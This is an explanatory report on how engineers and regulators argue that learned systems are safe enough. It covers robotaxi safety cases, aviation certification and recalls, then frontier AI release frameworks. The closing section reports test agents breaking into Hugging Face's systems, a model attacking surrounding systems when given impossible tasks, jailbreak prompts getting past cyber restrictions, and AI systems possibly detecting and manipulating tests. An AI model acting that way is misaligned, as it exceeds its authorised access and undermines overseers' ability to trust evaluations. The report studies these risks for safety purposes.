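- A behaviour monitor keeps the outputs within limits that engineers know to be safe. Tight limits make the system safer but may remove the benefit of using a learned component at all.

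The monitor can also brake when there is no danger, and if engineers make it less sensitive to prevent this, it will miss more real dangers. A car has no action that is safe in almost every situation, as shutdown is for a reactor. Stopping in a tunnel or on a railway crossing, for example, can be more dangerous than driving on. The argument for monitors is strongest for machines that can stop safely, such as a robot in a fenced area, and weaker for a taxi on a busy road.

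### Restricting where the system works

Engineers can also avoid an extreme claim by narrowing the operational design domain. If a car's cameras work poorly in the dark, its maker can restrict it to daytime driving. The risk at night then no longer matters, however large or uncertain it is.

The restriction helps only if the system reliably detects when it is about to leave the permitted conditions. A map and a satellite receiver can usually enforce a geographic boundary. A requirement for good light is harder to enforce, because the system has to judge the light from the same images that poor light degrades. Adelard suggests changing the surroundings in such cases, for instance by installing lamps and a light meter. That is practical in a warehouse or a nuclear plant but not across a city. Even geographic boundaries can fail. A routing error sent a Waymo car onto a freeway it was not qualified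 to use.

A narrow domain also makes evidence easier to collect, since a fleet that drives only one set of streets soon encounters most of the common situations there. But narrowing the domain doesn't make the rare events on those streets any easier to count.

### How civil aviation certifies software

Airliners depend on software that nobody could have tested for a billion hours. Their regulators approve it by examining how the manufacturer developed it. The main guidance is DO-178C, which standards committees in America and Europe published in 2011 and 2012. The manufacturer first works out the worst effect that a software failure could have on the aircraft. This determines the software's level, and the level determines how many objectives the developers must meet:

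| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

The objectives cover planning, requirements, design, coding, testing and change control. For example, developers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. At level A, tests must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the program lowers the landing gear when the speed is low *and* the pilot has moved the lever, the tests must vary the speed and the lever separately.

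The committee chose this approach because it could not find a better one. It considered methods for estimating the failure rate of software after testing and concluded that none gave sufficiently trustworthy results. Butler and Finelli's calculations, published the year after an earlier edition of the guidance, support that conclusion. The regulators kept their numerical limits for hardware, where engineers have data on how parts wear out.

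Ashmore accepts that the large amount of safety-critical software in use demonstrates the value of this approach, but shows that leaving out a failure probability for the software can lead engineers to improve the wrong part. In his example, an aircraft function fails if one part fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The single part fails with probability 1 in 100,000 and the backup with probability 1 in 100. Engineers who have no figure for the program may enter an absurdly low one, such as 1 in 10³¹, and conclude that they should improve the single part. If the program really fails with probability 1 in 100, the combination of program and backup accounts for about 90% of the failures. Making the backup ten times less likely to fail would then reduce total failures by 82%, compared with 8% for the same improvement to the single part.

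The work required at each level is only loosely related to a failure rate. Regulators typically tolerate a catastrophic failure once per billion flight hours and a hazardous one once per 10 million, a hundredfold difference. Level A, for catastrophic failures, adds two objectives and twelve independent checks to level B, for hazardous failures. Those additions may well be worthwhile, but nobody has shown that they make software a hundred times more reliable.

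Careful development also does little to make a system safe if its requirements are wrong. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function that could push the nose down relied on a single sensor at a time. When that sensor gave false readings, the software behaved as specified, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. The manufacturer had also underestimated how severe a failure of the function could be, and the rigour that DO-178C requires depends on that judgement.

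### Extending aviation's method to machine learning

A neural network can meet some of these objectives without becoming safer. Its code performs mostly the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single image may exercise nearly all of it. Its behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, and engineers cannot trace any one of them to a requirement such as "detect aircraft on the runway".

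The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in proposing a substitute, which it calls learning assurance. In a 2024 concept paper, it asks developers to define the operating conditions, show that the training and test data cover them, and demonstrate that the trained model performs as well on new data as on the data used to develop it. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them and leaves more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025 the agency published its first regulatory proposal on AI, based on this work, and was still collecting comments at the start of 2026.

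In a 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration treats models that stay fixed after training differently from those that keep learning in service, and proposes starting with uses where failure matters least. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods, so a manufacturer cannot use it to certify anything. A joint American and European committee has also been drafting a standard for learned components in aircraft.

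This caution leaves companies that want to fly sooner without rules to follow. Asaadi and colleagues report that safety cases have persuaded regulators where aviation rules do not yet exist, such as for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. Their taxiing aircraft combines several of these approaches. The learned network only estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and conventional software steers it.

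### Claims, evidence and defeaters

The top claim of a safety case, that the system is safe enough, is usually too broad to test, so the people writing the case break it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. They also have to explain why the narrower claims together establish the broader one. Bloomfield and colleagues call this explanation a side claim and consider it the most important part of their argument for monitors.

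A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the step that leads to it. Here is a fragment for an imaginary robotaxi with a learned planner and a simple monitor:

- Claim: The car will stop before it hits a stationary object in its lane, whatever the planner commands.
- Supporting claim 1: The monitor brakes whenever the distance to an object falls below the stopping distance. Evidence: a test of every possible input to its logic.
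- Supporting claim 2: The brakes stop the car within the distance that the monitor assumes. Evidence: 500 stops on a wet track.
- Side claim: These two claims are enough, because the monitor has its own radar and does not depend on the planner's cameras.
- Defeater: To prevent false alarms from bridges and signs, the radar ignores most things that do not move. It may therefore ignore a parked lorry.
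- Response: The engineers add a laser scanner that detects stationary objects, test it against parked vehicles in rain and fog, and limit the car's speed to what the scanner's range allows.

Both items of evidence in the fragment were sound, since the monitor's logic was correct for every input and the brakes worked. The car could still have hit the lorry, because the side claim rested on the false assumption that a separate radar would supply the right input. A long list of successful tests might have hidden this mistake, whereas a written argument gives critics a specific sentence to challenge.

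Some defeaters show that a claim is false, as when the car hits a parked lorry in a test. Others only remove the reason for believing it, as when someone discovers that the track was dry during the braking tests. Authors can answer a defeater with new evidence, a change to the design or a narrower claim. If they can do none of these, they should record the doubt so that the decision-maker can weigh it.

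### UL 4600 and Waymo's readiness decision

UL 4600, first published in 2020 with Philip Koopman as its principal author, centres the assessment on a safety case. The standard lists many dangers and common mistakes that whoever writes the case must address or show to be irrelevant. It does not prescribe a particular technology, a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate. ISO 21448 also ends with an argument for or against release, but UL 4600 covers more subjects, including maintenance, software tools and the company's safety culture.

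The standard requires an independent assessment, though the assessor may work for the same company. It also requires the company to check the safety case's claims while the system is in service, using the safety performance indicators that Koopman and Wagner recommend.

Waymo's approach to safety cases, published in 2023, divides hazards into three layers. The architectural layer covers the vehicle and its equipment, such as a failed steering motor. The behavioural layer covers how the car drives, and the operational layer covers what happens in service, such as a passenger leaving a door open. Waymo also checks whether the safety case's argument is sound and whether the evidence supports it.

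The Safety Board makes the final decision, so particular people are responsible for weighing different kinds of evidence. For example, the board can refuse a release that has very few predicted collisions because it appears to respond poorly to police officers.

Outsiders can examine the reasoning behind Waymo's method but not most of how Waymo applies it. Without the company's numerical targets, they cannot tell how close a given release came to missing them. The board members also work for a company that gains when they approve a release. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes is some evidence that the process works, but it cannot show how much of the result is due to the safety case rather than the car itself.

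### ALARP in practice

In Britain, a safety case usually has to show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The owner may therefore leave out a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose adding a second sensor across a whole fleet would cost £12 million, and the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million and considers a cost grossly disproportionate if it is more than three times the benefit. The owner must then add the sensor if doing so would prevent at least two deaths.

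That calculation needs an estimate of the deaths prevented, which is hard to make when the remaining risk cannot be bounded. If the defensible estimates run from 0.1 to 20 deaths, the company can justify either fitting the sensor or leaving it out. Inspectors therefore rely mainly on good practice. ONR expects an operator to follow the relevant standards, to compensate for any departure from them, and to explain why further measures are not reasonably practicable. This works well for boilers and conventional software, where decades of accidents have shaped the standards. Standards for learned components are only a few years old, so following them is weaker evidence that the operator has done enough.

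ALARP is useful because it makes the owner consider whether the system needs a learned component at all, which a limit on the failure rate does not. Adelard explains that showing every permitted output to be safe is not enough to justify a learned component, because a random number generator with the same limits would also produce only safe outputs. The owner also has to show that the learned component is better than the conventional alternatives.

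Sometimes the comparison clearly favours the learned component. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission consider a machine that replaces people who handle radioactive material in a sealed box. The machine might damage the box, but that risk may be negligible compared with the radiation dose the workers would avoid.

ALARP sets no upper limit on risk. A company could take every affordable precaution and still have a car that kills people at twice the rate of human drivers. British regulators therefore combine ALARP with levels of risk that they will not normally tolerate, regardless of cost. Checking a system against those levels again requires some idea of how often it fails.

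### The Nimrod and the problem of confirmation

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct. Less than two years earlier, BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft that was supposed to find this kind of danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors. It rated the fire hazard in that part of the aircraft as improbable and left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave attributed the failure largely to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for 30 years. The people involved were documenting a conclusion they already held. QinetiQ, the company hired as independent adviser,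 supported the case without examining it properly.

The form of a safety case encourages this mistake, because its authors start from the claim that the system is safe and then look for evidence to support it. They usually work for the company that wants to sell or operate the system. A long, well-organised document can also make a weak argument look thorough. Learned components have so much test data that authors can nearly always find some in their favour.

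The people who judge the case also cannot easily tell how confident they should be. In an experiment that Hynes and Vanmarcke reported in 1976, seven leading geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it. Those engineers learned the answer within weeks, whereas assessors who approve systems that should fail only once in 10 million hours may go a whole career without learning whether any of their judgements were right. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that calculating confidence in an argument is still a research topic, and that assessors often simply judge that the remaining doubts no longer matter.

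Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was a bad one, and that a competent search would have identified the duct as a hazard. Haddon-Cave partly agreed. He recommended shorter cases that focus on risk and are written by the people who operate the aircraft, and he proposed renaming them "risk cases". The crash is therefore a strong reason not to treat a written argument as evidence of safety merely because it exists, though it gives little reason to abandon such arguments.

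The most promising remedy is to assign someone to prove the case wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops at which officials and outside experts from the United States and Germany looked for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the model arguments. The defeaters they collected included sensors and monitors that perform poorly in the same situations, and monitors that react too slowly. Reviewers can also write a counter-case for the opposite conclusion. These methods matter more now that researchers propose safety cases for frontier models.

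Independent reviewers need time, access and the authority to stop a release, and a nominally independent adviser may lack all three. Reviewers can also miss the same errors the authors missed, just as two sensors can both fail in rain. A company could test its reviewers by planting errors in a draft. If they find 12 of 20 planted errors and 30 real ones, a simple estimate is that they catch 60% of errors, so about 20 real ones remain. That estimate assumes that the real errors are no harder to find than the planted ones. It is probably too optimistic, because people can only plant kinds of error they already know about.

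## Whether a safe record covers a changed system

By the time anyone reads a robotaxi fleet's crash record, the company has usually replaced the software that produced it. Staged deployment and comparison with human drivers both use past driving to justify future driving, so they depend on how much of the record still applies after a company retrains its software or sends its cars to another city.

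A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and receives new software every six weeks drives only 24 million miles on each version. If the safety record starts over with every release, 24 million miles without a serious injury or death would be enough to show that a version causes fewer serious injuries than human drivers, which takes about 14 million miles, but not fewer deaths, which takes about 136 million. Staged expansion would also have to start again every six weeks. If the record never starts over, the company can count years of driving by software that no longer runs on any car, and claim far more than it knows about the current version.

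An old record supports a claim about a changed system only if the new version is no worse than the old one, the new setting is no harder, and the record captured the failures that matter. People who agree about the statistics can therefore still disagree about whether to release the system.

### How an improvement can add a fault

Engineers can partly check whether a new version is worse by replaying recorded drives through both versions. Where the two behave identically, the old record still applies. The risk that the change adds is at most

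P(the versions act differently) × P(the new action causes harm, given that they differ)

If the two versions act differently in one scenario in 1,000, and at most one in 100 of the new actions is harmful, the update adds at most one harmful failure per 100,000 scenarios. More of the safety record therefore still applies after a small change than after complete retraining. But a replay includes only situations that the fleet has recorded, and once the new version acts differently from the old one, engineers have to simulate how other road users would have reacted.

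Retraining is risky because a neural network uses many of the same internal numbers for every input. Training it to recognise fallen branches may change how it responds to cyclists. Changes to one part of a system can also expose a weakness in another, as happened at Waymo in 2025.

Waymo's cars had long had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo reported this to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which states that the behaviour appeared only with that release. Miles driven before the release therefore could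 not have revealed it, however many there were.

Engineers can quickly check whether a repair worked if the fault caused frequent errors, but not if it caused one death per 100 million miles. Waymo reported 12 citations related to school buses between 25 September and 14 November, about one every four days. If the cars kept meeting as many school buses, 13 days without a citation would show at 95% confidence that the rate had fallen.

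### Why winter driving says only so much about summer

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* studies a car whose setting changes while its software stays the same. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, which finds the lowest confidence in a claim that is consistent with an assessor's stated beliefs. In the paper's example, 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer scenarios are adverse. For each season, the assessor is 80% sure that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The assessor is also 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. The goal is to support the claim that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000.

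Confidence in the claim is 0.844 with 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter evidence. Adding up to 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899, where it levels off.

A simplified calculation shows why. The assessor's beliefs are consistent with these probabilities, where "safe" means that the car meets the goal of one failure in 10,000 and "unsafe" means that it fails in slightly more than one in 1,000:

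| | Safe in summer | Unsafe in summer |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe in winter** | 70% | 10% |
| **Unsafe in winter** | 10% | 10% |

Winter driving can rule out only the bottom row. Ruling it out completely would give 87.5% confidence that the car is safe in summer, or odds of seven to one. The 200 summer scenarios raise that confidence to about 89%, close to where the paper's curve flattens. The car may still be safe in winter but unsafe in summer, and more winter driving cannot reduce that doubt.

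If the assessor were 99% sure that summer is no worse, the same calculation would give about 99% confidence. Studying how two settings differ can therefore raise confidence more than driving extra miles in the old one. The paper's exact figures need some caution, because the worst-case formula for a single setting gives 0.827 for the 200 summer scenarios alone, and the paper omits the proof of its theorem.

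The example does not cover software updates, which are left to future work. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* reports that Littlewood and others have applied similar "no worse" reasoning to a system that replaces an older one. The mathematics carries over easily, but the 90% is harder to justify. Weather records can show that summer brings less rain, but no comparable statistic shows that a retrained network is no worse than its predecessor.

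A long clean record can lower confidence if the assessor suspects that failures cluster. An unreliable car may run for months without trouble while conditions stay easy, so its record may reflect the conditions more than the car. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, with any such suspicion, worst-case confidence rises at first and then falls towards zero as the clean record grows.

### Records that omit failures or their type

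Salako and Muhammad mainly study how much detail a record needs. They consider a safety monitor that can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a danger. Their assessor starts 90% sure that the monitor errs at most about once in 9 billion decisions, and wants to reach 95% confidence in a weaker claim.

Whether the record distinguishes the two kinds of error makes a difference only after the monitor fails. Suppose it fails once, after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows the type of error, and believes that even a good monitor makes a few errors of each type, needs roughly 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. That is about a thousand times as many as are needed when the record shows only that some failure occurred.

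After a monitor fails, an assessor may never regain confidence in it if they cannot rule out that a good monitor makes only one type of error. For example, if a good monitor sometimes brakes unnecessarily but never misses a danger, a single missed danger would prove that this monitor is not good. Recording only "one failure", without its type, hides that possibility and makes confidence look easier to regain than it is. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible mix of failure types and using the lowest. They limit their results to the time between major software updates or changes in the environment.

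Their model assumes that the record includes every failure and labels it correctly, but real records also miss some failures. If a log records only a share c of failures, n miles without a recorded failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/(cn) per mile instead of 3/n. Recording only half of the failures therefore doubles the limit. If the log never records a certain kind of failure, such as entering a closed lane without hitting anything, it provides no limit on that kind.

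### Cruise's permits

On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate driverless cars. Three weeks earlier, in the crash that Koopman discusses, the robotaxi had stopped and then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet.

Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision. It estimated that, without the change, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury might occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have a 61% to 95% chance of driving 5 million miles without one. Cruise had published a favourable comparison with human drivers, but it covered only the first million driverless miles, so it provided almost no evidence about this danger.

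The department also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information by first showing officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown them the full video. A regulator that cannot trust a company to report what happened in a crash has little reason to rely on an average the company calculates from its own reports.

### Errors that came back

Averages can also miss a defect that has caused no collisions, as Waymo's school-bus recall shows. When Waymo announced the recall, it cited twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers have, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). The defect had caused no collision, so it had not affected that average. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and still decided to recall the software.

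Every affected car had the corrective software update by 17 November 2025. Three days later, the Austin school district complained of 19 violations, five of which happened after Waymo had told the district about the update, as The Washington Times reported. Some of those five may have involved cars that did not yet have it.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later case with a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so comparing the robotaxi with the surrounding traffic would hardly have counted against it.

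In November 2026 the regulator began to examine whether Waymo's repair had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports the regulator's statement that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo completed the repair. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school-bus citation since March. Both statements can be true if the incidents after the repair happened mainly during the winter, or if police did not issue citations for some of them.

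The freeway errors were more persistent. Waymo described the spring events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, summarised those of the autumn:

| 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cases of cars driving past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix | Freeway restrictions until Waymo improved its handling of closures |
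| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | New restrictions, then new software on every car by 29 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | At least eight similar incidents | Another software update on 6 November |
| Days later | Three cars enter lanes closed off with cones | Another recall |

California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it filed the new recall on 19 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, its whole driverless fleet.

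Waymo's injury average excludes freeways, and the autumn closed-lane events would not have changed it anyway, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them. The company had a strong record on city streets but was expanding into a setting with different dangers. The spring events had several causes, so fixing one would leave the others in place. In Phoenix the cars did not recognise closure signs. In the Bay Area the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

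Waymo calls such recalls standard steps in refining its technology, and it restricted the cars before anyone was reported hurt. That is a fair defence of its monitoring, but it does not show that each repair worked. If a repair failed, a car could enter a closed lane where people are working.

More of a system's safety record usually still applies after restricting its use than after rewriting its software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), after a car entered a flooded road in April 2026, Waymo stopped driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This interim measure did not change the driving software, so past miles on dry roads remained as informative as before.

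### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device in advance. Under a law passed in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again.

According to the agency's 2024 guidance for AI-enabled devices, a plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that finds tumours in scans might get permission to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. The plan would specify the data, the minimum accuracy and what happens if an update fails its tests. The device must keep its intended use, and a change outside the plan generally needs a new application.

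The plan requires the manufacturer to state in advance which changes the existing evidence covers. It works best for a narrow task with a measurable error rate. For a robotaxi, permission to "improve the prediction of other road users" would be far too broad, since a change of that kind caused the school-bus error. A plan could require tests with school buses, but only if someone had thought to include them.

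If each update may be up to 2% worse than the last, 20 updates could make the system 49% worse (1.02²⁰ = 1.49). Developers should therefore compare each update with the version the regulator originally approved as well as with the one before it. Similarly, when a manufacturer uses an older device as the benchmark for a new one, American law requires the benchmark to be the version that existed before any changes under the plan.

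A bad update can also pass a test by luck. If a test has a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable version, a developer who tries 20 such versions has a 64% chance that at least one passes. Keeping that chance at 5% would require a test that passes an unacceptable version about once in 400 attempts.

### Crash rates by software version

Companies could settle much of this dispute by publishing crashes and miles driven for each software version and setting. Crash rates that stayed steady or fell through dozens of releases would be good evidence that a safety record carries over to new versions. Sudden jumps after some releases would support resetting at least part of the record with every release.

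The comparison is feasible for injuries. At Waymo's average of about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a new version that is no worse would have about 10 in 15 million miles. Its chance of having 16 or more would be less than 5%, compared with about 84% for a version twice as dangerous. The imaginary fleet that gets a new version every six weeks would drive that far in less than four weeks. Deaths are too rare for the same test, so any claim about them would still have to combine data from many versions.

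For errors that rarely cause a crash, companies would need to publish how often each version encountered the situation and how often it made the error. If a new version met 3,000 stopped school buses in representative traffic and passed none of them illegally, that would support an upper limit of about one violation per 1,000 encounters, regardless of how earlier versions had performed.

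## How frontier model releases are decided now

No frontier model has a safety record comparable to Waymo's 271 million miles, so developers decide on releases mainly by testing what a model can do. Each leading company has published its own framework that lists dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A capability threshold is the level of such an ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Each company judges for itself whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

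### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes three arguments a developer can make that a model is safe enough: the model cannot do the dangerous thing, safeguards would prevent harm even if it could, or the model is unlikely to try. The first argument is enough for a model below the capability thresholds. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, any model that reaches none of the thresholds is acceptable, because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. Above a threshold, the developer has to rely on safeguards or on evidence about how the model behaves.

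Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from April 2025, also use thresholds:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
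| What a threshold triggers | Planned safeguards and a published risk assessment | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development too | An assessment of residual risk, with a safety case at the higher thresholds |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | An "appropriate governance function" |

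The same model ability can have different consequences at different companies. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, while OpenAI restricts a model that reaches its highest cyber threshold even before anyone plans to release it.

None of the three frameworks sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. OpenAI requires that risks be "sufficiently minimized", and Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that safety practices for frontier AI often depart from established risk management and may even undermine it.

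Some thresholds are hard to define even when they don't involve a probability. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the rate of progress. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency would each normally triple in a year, their combined gain would be 9-fold at the normal rate and 81-fold at the doubled rate. In July 2026 the company clarified that the threshold is not met if AI only offsets a slowdown that has other causes, leaving overall progress constant. A model could therefore do much of the company's research without reaching the threshold.

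### Who signs

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of implementing the policy, approve a Risk Report every three to six months and any deployment plans that depend on it. Between reports, the company publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards.

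Anthropic requires a full outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a model reaches the threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out important information. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report and can object if they think the public version is misleading.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of the company's own leaders. It recommends safeguards, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Google does not publish which person or committee makes up its "governance function", so outsiders cannot tell who would be responsible for a bad decision.

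### When tests cannot rule an ability out

A model may fail a test because it lacks an ability, or because the testers gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. In the second case, someone else may later get the same model to pass. Developers have therefore adopted the rule that if tests can't rule out a dangerous ability, they assume the model has it and add the safeguards that ability would require.

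Anthropic added this rule to its policy in October 2024, when it began to require an affirmative case that a model is sufficiently far from each threshold. In the same revision, it dropped a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing power, because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. Google uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning before a model reaches the actual thresholds. It also sets an early threshold for misalignment at the point where Google "cannot rule out" that a model could significantly undermine human control.

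A simple calculation shows why the rule makes sense. Suppose safeguards would prevent harm 1,000 times as great as the burden they impose if the model has the ability, and no harm otherwise. They are then worth adding whenever the chance that the model has the ability is above 1 in 1,000. Inconclusive tests can rarely justify an estimate below that. The rule is a mild application of the precautionary principle, since it calls for safeguards but still permits release.

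However, it doesn't show that the safeguards work. Once a developer assumes the ability is present, the question becomes how often someone will get past the safeguards, and nobody can answer that with a number.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic applied the rule when it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. The threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for people with a basic technical education. Anthropic knew the model was better at such tasks than earlier models. In one trial, people who used it wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons that scored about 2.5 times as high as plans by people who had only the internet. Anthropic did not know whether better plans would enable anyone to carry out an attack, and it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

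Anthropic therefore activated stricter protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included separate models, called classifiers, that screen conversations for dangerous requests, and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic released Opus 4 with these protections to paying customers and developers. Free users received the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which stayed under the older, less strict standard.

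Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it was about to apply, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal the model. This reasoning is plausible, but the timing raises doubt about whether it led to the change or was found afterward to justify meeting the deadline.

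OpenAI followed on July 17, 2025, with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a web browser and other software. OpenAI rates a model High if it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but treated it as High anyway and released it to subscribers with additional monitoring and stricter refusals on biology. The company had already set out stronger safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

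The assumption had little downside in both cases, because few users need detailed help with dangerous pathogens. Cybersecurity is harder, because an engineer trying to repair a flaw and a criminal trying to exploit it begin with the same request.

### Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the cyber abilities of Astra, a model still in development. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a general goal. Early tests and expert opinion suggested that Astra might be Critical, but OpenAI had not finished assessing it. OpenAI released nothing at this stage. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger security requirements, because a Critical rating applies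 to development as well as release.

OpenAI already had reason to worry about work inside its own laboratory, because agents running a cyber test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the company's latest models intended for release. It also describes new monitors that check models' actions and reasoning during training. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models being watched.

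By September 1, Astra's ability was no longer in doubt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra built a series of exploits that escaped from a protected browser and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. In a test with 20 recently disclosed flaws, it found and used two others that were previously unknown.

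OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard public version refuses advanced cyber tasks, including writing code to show that a flaw can be exploited. A small group of testers received access for advanced work, and OpenAI planned to extend it to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

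The case for release therefore depended on safeguards against two dangers, malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI's evidence was a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused prompts designed to get around its cyber restrictions | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard or impossible task | 56% | 0% |

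In the first test, the share of prompts that succeeded fell from 41% to 8.5%. If every prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within eight attempts (1 − 0.915⁸ = 0.51). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers and stricter limits for suspicious accounts. But the calculation shows why the refusal rate alone could not justify the release.

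The second result is encouraging but can support only a limited claim. By the zero-failure bound, 300 tests without an attempted attack would not rule out an attempt rate of about 1 in 100. Even that bound assumes the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing.

OpenAI concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It did not give a probability, and it warned that the safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, even outside cybersecurity.

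Later in September, OpenAI proposed a stricter procedure for future models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company treats a full safety case as a goal, because each new level of ability can bring behaviour that is hard to predict.

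### Anthropic gives up the unilateral pause

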